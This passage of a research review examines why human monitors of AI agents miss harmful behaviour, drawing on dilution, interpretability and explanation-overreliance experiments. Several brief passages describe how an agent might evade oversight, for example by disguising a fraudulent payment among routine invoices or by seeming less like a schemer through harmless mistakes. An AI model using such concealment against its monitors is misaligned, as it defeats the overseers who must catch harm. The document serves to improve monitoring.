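When the event had raised the risk, irrelevant facts that made the company look good or bad diluted the judgment more than neutral ones did. The resemblance account can explain why even unflattering facts lowered suspicion. A company with problems unrelated to fraud may look badly run, and so less like the auditor's idea of a fraudster. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that makes clumsy, harmless mistakes might seem less like a schemer.

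In *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, Hoffman and Patton (1997) asked auditors to estimate the likelihood of fraud in six cases. Some auditors expected that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors, and the others were promised anonymity. Both groups gave lower estimates when a case included irrelevant facts, and accountability did not make this drop larger. But the accountable auditors gave higher estimates overall.

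Accountable auditors became readier to suspect fraud whether or not the file contained irrelevant material, which looks more like a lower criterion than better sensitivity. A lower criterion could still prevent some misses, but with more false alarms. However, the invented cases had no true answer, so nobody could calculate hits, false alarms or d′.

Auditors may differ from students because they have more to fear from missing a fraud than from suspecting an honest client. They are also used to having superiors review their work, and may still expect review when an experiment promises anonymity. Glover (1997) found that accountability did not change the dilution effect in auditors. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, later found that accountability affected both how often auditors showed dilution and how strongly,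 so its effect on auditors remains unsettled.

### A checklist of warning signs

Firms often give auditors a list of warning signs to keep them focused on relevant evidence. Wood (2012), in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, tested such a list on 140 audit seniors, the mid-level staff who do much of the work on an audit. The seniors came from the Big Four accounting firms and had 38 months' experience on average. They read about a fictional textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9.

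In the high-risk version, the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats and managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals. In the low-risk version, the other six directors were outsiders and managers received fixed salaries. Half of the seniors also read six irrelevant facts, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays and that new local tax rates had reduced its property taxes. Nine partners and managers had rated these facts as having almost no effect on fraud risk.

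| | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | −0.50 |
| High risk, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | +0.53 |
| Low risk, checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | −0.76 |
| Low risk, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | −0.24 |

Wood concluded that the checklist increased dilution. Ratings fell by an average of 0.63 points with the checklist and rose by 0.15 points without it, a difference that is only just significant on a one-sided test. She suggests that the checklist encouraged seniors to compare the company with a picture of a typical fraud, so anything that didn't match the picture reassured them.

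The high-risk results also allow a more favourable view of the checklist. It raised suspicion by nearly a point among seniors who read only relevant facts, while those who read the irrelevant facts gave almost the same rating with or without it. The irrelevant facts therefore seem to have cancelled a benefit of the checklist without making its users less suspicious than everyone else.

An older experiment that Wood describes is more worrying. Pincus (1989) found that auditors with a questionnaire about warning signs rated a fraudulent case as less risky than auditors without one did, while the questionnaire made no significant difference to ratings of an honest case. This means the auditors with the questionnaire were less sensitive to the difference between fraud and honesty. Pincus did not establish why, and dilution is only one possibility.

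### Does experience protect auditors?

The best evidence that more context can weaken monitors' judgment comes from Shelton (1999), *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*. Auditors judged whether a company was likely to stay in business, and irrelevant facts diluted the judgments of audit seniors but not those of managers and partners. The task was to assess financial health rather than detect deception, so experienced auditors could still be vulnerable when someone is actively deceiving them.

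*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reports two experiments with different results. In the first, 108 auditors and auditing students in Norway judged the likelihood of fraud from three warning signs, then read three irrelevant facts and judged again. When they answered with a probability and the new facts were favourable to the company, their estimates fell by an average of 25 percentage points. In the second, 110 people read irrelevant facts taken from Hoffman and Patton, and their estimates hardly changed. Practising auditors in the second experiment averaged more than eight years' experience, against about two and a half in the first, but experience did not predict the results within either experiment. The facts in the second were also more plainly irrelevant, which may better explain the difference.

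The 25-point fall was not necessarily a mistake. Only 1% of companies in the exercise were fraudulent, and the researchers' benchmark for the probability of fraud was about 8%. Before reading any irrelevant facts, participants who answered with a probability were off from this benchmark by an average of 54 points, so their estimates were mostly far too high. The later fall would have brought them closer to the benchmark. But the benchmark did not account for the three warning signs, so the right answer may have been well above 8%.

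Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, studied dilution in field data rather than in the laboratory. The judgments concerned the risk of misstatement in accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company. Dilution in field data can't be attributed to an experimenter planting irrelevant facts. But nobody screens the facts in a real file for relevance, so a milder judgment there may be justified.

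### When auditors know more about a warning sign

Relevant context can also cause problems. *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?* (Emory Business, 2012) describes an experiment in which 54 audit seniors planned an audit of an invented client. Those with better access to material about a serious weakness in the client's controls wrote worse plans. They tended to propose changes that were inefficient and would not have detected the fraud. This isn't dilution, since the material was relevant.

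Context helped in another experiment. NC State (2025) reports that auditors were less likely to act on a sign of fraud found by a data test if they had inherited the test than if they had helped to develop it. A short memo about how the test was developed reduced the problem. Monitors often receive alerts from software that other people built, and a similar note might make them take the alerts more seriously. Unlike a longer log, such a note helps them judge how much weight to give the evidence they already have.

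### Jurors and interviewers

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that dilution depends on how much diagnostic evidence there is. In one criminal case, details about the defendant's character changed jurors' attitudes towards him but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. That case contained more diagnostic evidence than earlier dilution experiments had. A second study varied the amount, and irrelevant details diluted judgments only when there was little diagnostic evidence.

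The averaging model similarly predicts that dilution does the most harm when a session contains only one revealing line. In the earlier example, twelve neutral facts lowered a monitor's suspicion from 90 to 60. With three equally damning facts instead of one, the same twelve would lower it only to 70.

Interviews let researchers check people's predictions against real outcomes. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades from their past grades and similar background information, with or without an interview. Their predictions were less accurate with the interview. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule, and the interviewers did not notice. The interviewers could make sense of almost anything they heard, much like the accountable students who saw emotional instability in Robert's love life. Unlike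 an interviewer, a monitor reading a transcript can't steer the conversation. But monitors who form a coherent picture of an agent from its messages could be equally wrong about how much they have learned.

### Can monitors set irrelevant facts aside?

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the diagnostic facts and stated them plainly in a short text, so participants didn't have to search for them. Wood's seniors finished in about 25 minutes, and she notes that a real audit would involve far more information over several days. A monitor with a sixty-page transcript has to find the revealing line first, so overload and dilution can both occur. It isn't clear how dilution changes over that length. Perry reports that Nisbett and colleagues found more dilution as they added neutral facts, but they used far less text than that. Monitors might also learn to skim routine entries, which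 would reduce dilution but make it easier to miss something.

Telling people to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones doesn't seem to be enough to prevent dilution. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried this in three experiments with 259 participants, and dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the irrelevant facts before making a judgment. This fits Wood's results, because her seniors also rated the irrelevant facts as close to worthless when she asked about them afterwards.

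This is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Igou and Bless in which a warning about relevance prevented dilution. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best for their explanation. Igou (2007) defended it in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*. Until the dispute is settled, removing irrelevant facts is safer than warning about them. A monitor could copy the suspicious lines onto a separate page, together with anything that might explain them, and judge the session from that page.

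It is hard to decide what to remove. Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 facts about a company, and all seven agreed on only five as signs of fraud. One fact was that the company's managers defended improper accounting as too small to matter, and the audit managers split four to three on whether this was a sign of fraud. When asked about three of the five unanimous signs, 58 of the 174 participants who completed the first experiment said that at least one did not indicate fraud. In the session with the fraudulent supplier, a monitor might discard the rule about phoning suppliers as standard text, although that rule makes the ticked box suspicious.

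Considering the opposite conclusion has also prevented dilution. In an experiment comparing several ways of thinking about the evidence, it was the only one that worked. Dilution persisted when participants tried to be unbiased or prepared to explain themselves to others. The researchers suggest that the opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point for correcting their judgment. A monitor about to pass a session could ask what the file would look like if the agent were stealing, and whether any line fits that. The exercise could backfire for a monitor about to flag a session, since it could lead them to invent innocent explanations for a real sign of harm.

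Having participants answer in frequencies instead of probabilities had a more limited effect. In the first experiment by Eilifsen and colleagues, favourable irrelevant facts lowered estimates by 25 percentage points when participants used probabilities and by 8 when they used frequencies, but the format made no significant difference to the shifts caused by neutral or unfavourable facts. Reminding people of professional standards has helped less. Perry showed some of her 149 accounting professionals excerpts from US auditing standards, and this did not consistently reduce dilution.

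Time pressure did reduce it in Glover's experiment, apparently because auditors with less time focused on the most relevant facts. But several other audit studies that Perry reviews found that time pressure made auditors less effective. A tight deadline might therefore help a monitor stay suspicious after seeing the revealing line, but make them less likely to see it at all.

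## A transparent price model that made its mistakes harder to catch

The important facts were hard to miss in most of the dilution experiments, but people can easily overlook such facts in a crowded display. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a prediction model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. The paper, published in final form in 2021, reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

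The researchers expected that seeing the model's workings would help people, but in three of the experiments it made them worse at correcting a large mistake. The mistakes were wrong apartment prices, so the experiments tested detection of errors, not of harmful behaviour.

### One prediction in four displays

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model. Such a model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave the simpler version of their model two features:

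price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used six more features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions' predictions were the same or nearly the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the versions, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, so the groups differed only in what the screen showed about the model. A fifth group had no model.

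The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and estimated the price themselves.

Ten of the twelve were ordinary apartments, and the model helped participants with these. Participants who had it were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, depending on the display, while those without it were off by $331,000. The model's average error was about $180,000, so people would have done better by copying its estimates.

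### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment was the main test of error detection. The researchers invented it, fitting one bedroom and three bathrooms into 726 square feet. The formula gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom the same apartment would come to $816,000, so the model was adding $700,000 for two extra bathrooms. An invented apartment has no real selling price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was too much. Their sales data support them: two real apartments with one bedroom and one bathroom, of 925 and 788 square feet, sold for $925,000 and $1.17 million.

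The table shows the average estimates that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report for this apartment.

| Display | Experiment 1 (model: $1.5 million) | Experiment 2 (model: $150,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $1.25 million | $122,000 |

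In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients took about $70,000 off the model's price on average, compared with almost $200,000 for people who could not. Participants departed significantly less from the model when its coefficients were visible (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The second experiment divided all prices by ten, in case New York's property market had confused people, and found the same pattern in 750 new participants (p < 0.001).

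The group that corrected the model's mistakes least was shown their cause most clearly. Their screen displayed only two coefficients, one of which added $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom.

People who could see the model's coefficients overrode it a little more where it was fairly reliable and less where it was badly wrong, so they were not simply more deferential. On the ordinary apartments in the first experiment, the two groups with visible coefficients gave estimates that differed from the model's by $155,000 and $164,000 on average, compared with $144,000 and $151,000 in the groups with hidden ones. The overall pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of criterion, although d′ can't be calculated because participants gave price estimates rather than flags.

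### A weaker result for a real apartment

Just before pricing the invented apartment, participants priced a real 750-square-foot one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model predicted $1.10 million.

In the first experiment, the displays made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model (p = 0.379). In the second, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was also not significant (p = 0.069). The researchers suggest that the layout may not have been unusual enough.

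The researchers could also compare the estimates with this apartment's actual price. Seeing the model's coefficients made people less accurate in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). The researchers had planned to examine such errors, without predicting a direction, but they present this result among the analyses they had not specified beforehand. The two measures may disagree because the first, distance from the model's price, ignores direction. It treats an estimate $100,000 above the model's price the same as one $100,000 below it. People with no model had the smallest errors on this apartment.

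### When people made their own estimates first

In the third experiment, 999 participants priced all twelve apartments before hearing about a model. They then saw each apartment again with their first estimate and the model's price, and could revise their estimate. This time, showing the model's coefficients did not significantly change how far participants departed from its price on either unusual apartment (p = 0.337 for the real one and 0.847 for the invented one).

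Participants were still using the model. The researchers measured its influence as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price. It averaged 0.64 in both groups with visible coefficients, against 0.55 and 0.60 in the groups with hidden ones. The preregistered comparison, between two visible coefficients and eight hidden ones, was not significant, but an analysis of all four groups found that visibility increased the model's influence (p = 0.001). Seeing the coefficients therefore still drew people towards the model, as explanations of AI advice sometimes do, but it no longer made them measurably worse at correcting the odd apartments.

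Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing the apartments first made people pay more attention to each layout. But this experiment is only loosely comparable to the earlier ones, because the practice round was shorter and participants no longer guessed the model's prediction. With about 200 people in each group, it could also have missed a small difference.

In a pilot, participants priced one apartment, saw the model, revised their estimate and went on to the next. Those who saw the two coefficients began to give first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did, before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned the formula. Monitors' first judgments could be influenced in the same way, even if they judge each session before opening the AI's explanation, because they may have learned from earlier explanations to interpret sessions as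 the AI does.

### Pointing out the oddity

The fourth experiment tested overload more directly. It used only the two-feature model, and its 800 participants did not guess the model's predictions. For half of them, the researchers flagged each odd apartment with a red note, telling them that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

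| | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible, no note | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no note | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, note | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, note | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the note, people who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less than those who didn't, by $110,000 on each apartment (p < 0.001 for both). With the note, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to a non-significant $50,000 for the smaller one (p = 0.101).

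The researchers report no direct test of whether the note changed the gap, and finding a significant gap in one condition but not in the other does not establish that it did. A rough calculation from the published averages and t values puts the change at about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment and 1.4 for the smaller. The note probably closed the gap for the larger apartment, but chance could explain the change for the smaller one.

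### Missing the oddity or giving it too little weight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible coefficients caused information overload, by which they mean that a crowded screen draws attention away from some of its contents, not that people have too much to hold in memory. Memory may matter too. They cite Lage and colleagues (2019), whose *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* found that laypeople's ability to work out a model's predictions depended on the model's size and on how many separate ideas it contained.

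The results fit overload better than dilution. Suppose a participant had noticed the three bathrooms but given them too little weight because of all the other numbers. A note repeating the fact would tell this person nothing new, and the other numbers would still be on the screen. Someone who had missed the bathrooms would gain much more from the note. The third experiment also fits overload better. In the fraud experiments by Eilifsen and colleagues, irrelevant facts could weaken a judgment that people had already made. Participants in the third experiment also saw the coefficients after making a first judgment, but this did no measurable damage to their estimates for the odd apartments.

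The coefficients were also relevant, so this was not strictly a test of dilution. The $350,000 for each bathroom made the price wrong, and the researchers used the coefficients to work out what kind of apartment the model would overprice. But they were looking for a weakness in the model, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

There is still some doubt that overload explains the result. Besides pointing out the layout, the note included a request to act on it, which could have helped someone who had noticed the bathrooms but thought little of them. Participants may also have found the model persuasive. Someone who read that each bathroom adds $350,000 may have decided that three bathrooms justified the price, and the note could have undermined that reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure what participants were thinking. A plainer note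 that gave only the number of rooms, followed by a question about what people had noticed before reading it, would help separate these explanations.

In the first experiment, the group with eight visible coefficients corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment by $100,000 more than the group with two. If too much detail was the cause, the group with eight should have done worst. The researchers do find signs of overload in this group in other post hoc analyses of the first two experiments. On ordinary apartments, it was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed the model least and made the least accurate estimates. The differences in accuracy were small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment and 3% in the second. Perhaps a confusing model made people more willing to depart from it everywhere, including where it was wrong.

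### Anchoring as an alternative

This pattern could be due to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. People who saw two coefficients guessed the prediction most accurately. In the first experiment, their guesses for ordinary apartments were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups.

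When the model overprices an apartment, a person who accurately guesses its prediction starts from a number that is too high, which may pull up their own estimate. People who could not see the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they started from a lower guess. In the third experiment, everyone started from an estimate they had made before seeing any model, which could be why the gap disappeared.

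The fourth experiment is the best evidence that anchoring on these guesses was not the main cause. Participants made no guesses, yet without the note the gap on the same apartment was $110,000, compared with $120,000 between the two-feature groups in the first experiment. If the guesses had caused most of the gap, removing them should have shrunk it more. Some people may still have worked out the formula's answer in their heads, so the experiment did not rule out anchoring completely.

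The model's price may have anchored everyone's estimates. Even with the note, participants valued the larger odd apartment at $1.27 million on average, more than either of the two similar one-bathroom apartments had sold for. People who notice that something is wrong may therefore not fully correct for it while the wrong price stays on the screen.

### How far this carries over to monitoring

The main finding has held up in repeated tests. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price for the invented apartment less in the first two experiments and in the part of the fourth without a note. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code. But the same team ran all these tests, and each used the same invented apartment. The fourth experiment added only one more, with the same number of rooms. The repetitions are therefore weak evidence about other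 kinds of mistake, and results for the one real unusual apartment were less consistent.

The participants were laypeople on a flat fee, so bad estimates didn't reduce their pay, and the model was far simpler than most AI systems. Professionals might do better, but training doesn't guarantee it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020), which the researchers cite, found that data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for explaining models.

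The experiment also differs from monitoring in where the sign of trouble appeared. Everyone could see the number of bathrooms, so people could spot the odd layout without the coefficients. In the invented session with the fraudulent supplier, the clearest sign of harm was in the agent's reasoning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, as an idea that still needs testing, hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. Doing this with an agent's reasoning could hide the only line that would have prompted a monitor to ask for it.

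Their suggestion of alerting people to unusual cases, perhaps with a second model trained to find them, has better support because the red note worked. But the researchers wrote the note knowing exactly where the model would fail, and showed it only on apartments that warranted it. A real alert would sometimes flag harmless sessions and miss harmful ones. The experiment does not show whether people would become careless about cases without a note. An agent trying to conceal a payment to a fraudster would also have reason to make it look like the other 37 invoices, and a program that searches for unusual cases might then miss it.

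## Explanations of AI advice: when they raise overreliance and when they lower it

The coefficients in the apartment experiments described how a model priced every apartment. More often, an explanation supports a single piece of advice, for example by giving reasons why one answer is right. Developers hope explanations will expose bad advice, because the reasons for a wrong answer should look weaker than the reasons for a right one. Explanations have exposed bad advice in some experiments, but in others they have led people to accept more of it.

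Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. Most experimenters measure the share of wrong outputs that people accept, which also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe a stricter measure, the share of initially correct answers that people keep after seeing wrong advice. This requires people to answer twice. Experimenters who ask only once can instead compare groups with and without an explanation.

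In signal detection terms, rejecting wrong advice is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. The wrong advice in the experiments below was not harmful or deceptive.

### Explanations that persuaded people either way

By 2020, several teams had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People would have done better by copying the AI every time, so the improvement could have come from blind trust.

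Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each of their 1,626 participants did one of three tasks. They decided whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

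Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote up to two sentences supporting the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Participants learned after each question whether they had answered correctly, and they earned more for correct answers.

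On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, and accuracy was 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any task. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, however, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They were more willing to agree with the AI, which seems to reflect a higher criterion for rejecting its advice rather than better sensitivity to whether the advice was correct.

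In a sample of comments from participants who had seen explanations, only 5% described using them to test the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said the highlights had helped them read faster, but reading faster could mean skipping the sentence that shows the AI is wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so the researchers suggest that participants spotted some obvious mistakes early on and learned to trust the AI less. Feedback after every review would have helped them do this, whereas a monitor who passes a harmful session may never learn of the mistake.

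Bansal and colleagues also tried showing participants the case for the AI's second choice, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. The selective version made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but not significantly more accurate overall. Participants who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept bad advice when checking it takes too much effort. For example, checking the explanation for an AI's answer to an LSAT question takes about as much work as solving the question, so many people simply accept the answer. On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance if they make checking much easier than doing the task.

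A simple formula captures the choice for a monitor, who has to detect a problem but not fix it. Let e be the chance that something is wrong, V the value of catching it and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

e × V > k

Suppose a monitor believes that one session in 200 is harmful and values catching it as much as ten hours (600 minutes) of work. A check is then worth at most 600 ÷ 200 = 3 minutes. That is enough to look up a call in the phone records, but not to read a sixty-page transcript. This calculation assumes that a check always finds the problem. People don't literally do this sum, but Vasconcelos and colleagues think they subconsciously weigh the effort against the benefits. The calculation still suggests why monitors might stop checking when harm is rare, even if each case is serious.

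Five studies with 731 participants tested this account. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit, which was right 80% of the time, and highlighted a route to it on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first study, mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on the small and medium mazes, but on the large ones it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. This fits fairly well with the idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer much easier to check. People can solve a small maze without help, while tracing a line through a large one is much quicker than searching for the exit. The researchers had also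 expected an improvement on medium mazes but did not find one.

The second study gives the clearest evidence that the effort of checking matters. Some participants received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which they had to follow on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the same route highlighted, on both medium and large mazes, and they did no better than those who got no explanation.

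In the third study, one version of the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but that is a small group. The display also worked only because the software already had the error's location, just as the researchers knew where the error was when they wrote the red note in the apartment experiments.

In the fourth study, 114 people earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. In the last study, 76 people could give up some pay for an explanation. They gave up more for highlighted routes than for written ones, and more on medium mazes than on small ones.

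Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a valid route proves that the exit is right and a route through a wall proves that the AI has not found a way out. Highlighted words in a beer review offer no such proof, since a reader can see "delicious" and still not know whether the rest of the review is negative.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, build a general theory on this. They argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. The apartment experiments fit this theory, since the coefficients showed how the model had reached its price but not what the apartment was worth.

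### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can rely on it. Participants judged the nutritional content of food from photographs, and in one version they had to wait before seeing the AI's explanation.

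Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from a general reluctance to follow the AI, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues saw with explanations. For a monitor, this would mean fewer misses but more false alarms.

Forcing also takes effort and patience, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its monitoring software by asking monitors which version they preferred could end up with the one that lets the most errors through. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by increasing the effort needed to accept advice without thinking. It doesn't reduce the effort of checking, so monitors with hundreds of sessions to review would have good reason to look for ways around it.

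### Explanations and sources from language models

Bansal and colleagues tested brief explanations, whereas current language models support their answers with fluent paragraphs, often with links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared the effects of the paragraphs and the links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025).

Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered first and was right half the time, though participants did not know this. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers prepared all the responses using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

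The table shows how often participants rejected Theta's answers. The values of d′ and c come from applying the usual formulas to the published averages. They are rough, because the averages combine different people and questions.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (hits) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
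| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Without supporting material, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, so d′ was negative. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

Explanations mainly raised the criterion, so people rejected fewer answers, both right and wrong, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Sources alone made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones and barely changed the criterion. But adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the improvement on wrong answers. People rejected 31.8% of wrong answers with sources alone and 23.1% with both.

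A company that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this problem. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have scored 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Explanations would have looked like the better choice, although people with sources caught nearly twice as many wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When people did open a source, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but ignored them. They also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. These comparisons don't prove that clicking caused the improvement, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, whereas fake or irrelevant sources might only make a wrong answer look more credible.

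Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against the answers they supported. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is half. Participants accepted 70% of these answers, even though they could have refuted them from the explanations alone. They accepted 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference.

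When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, explanations also raised participants' confidence in the wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. A monitor who reacted this way would be less likely to investigate further or ask a colleague.

Length alone can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) with 301 participants. Longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

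### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to real oversight. Human raters, some of them helped by an AI fact-checker, decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show raters any part of this output and hide the rest.

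The study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of these, and unassisted people did better. One group of raters worked without help, and nine others each saw a different version of the fact-checker's output. The groups averaged 72 raters each.

The table compares three of the groups. The researchers do not state how accurate the raters who saw both the reasoning and the verdicts were on sentences the AI got wrong, but this can be calculated from their other figures. For d′ and c, disagreeing with the AI's verdict counts as flagging an error, even if the rater was not shown that verdict.

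| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Search results and quotes were the only display that significantly improved raters' overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong (p < 0.001).

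The third group saw the same kinds of material as the second, plus the reasoning and verdicts, and corrected about 45% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 64% in the second group. This is good evidence that extra context can make people worse at catching errors, even when the useful evidence stays on the screen. The reasoning and verdicts seem to have persuaded raters, because the criterion rose sharply while sensitivity stayed close to that of unassisted raters. But overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays, because the reasoning and verdicts also led people to accept more correct conclusions.

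Raters who saw only an overall verdict, with no evidence or reasoning, were not significantly misled, though the result was close to the threshold. Adding the AI's confidence to the verdict produced significant overreliance (p = 0.042). Every display carried a warning that the material could be misleading, so a warning was evidently not enough to prevent overreliance.

Showing raters less was not always better. Those who saw search results without selected quotes were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than raters with no help, and took the longest. The quotes seem to have helped by directing raters to the relevant passages. Raters who saw quotes still spent more time on each sentence than unassisted raters did, so the quotes didn't help by making the whole task quicker.

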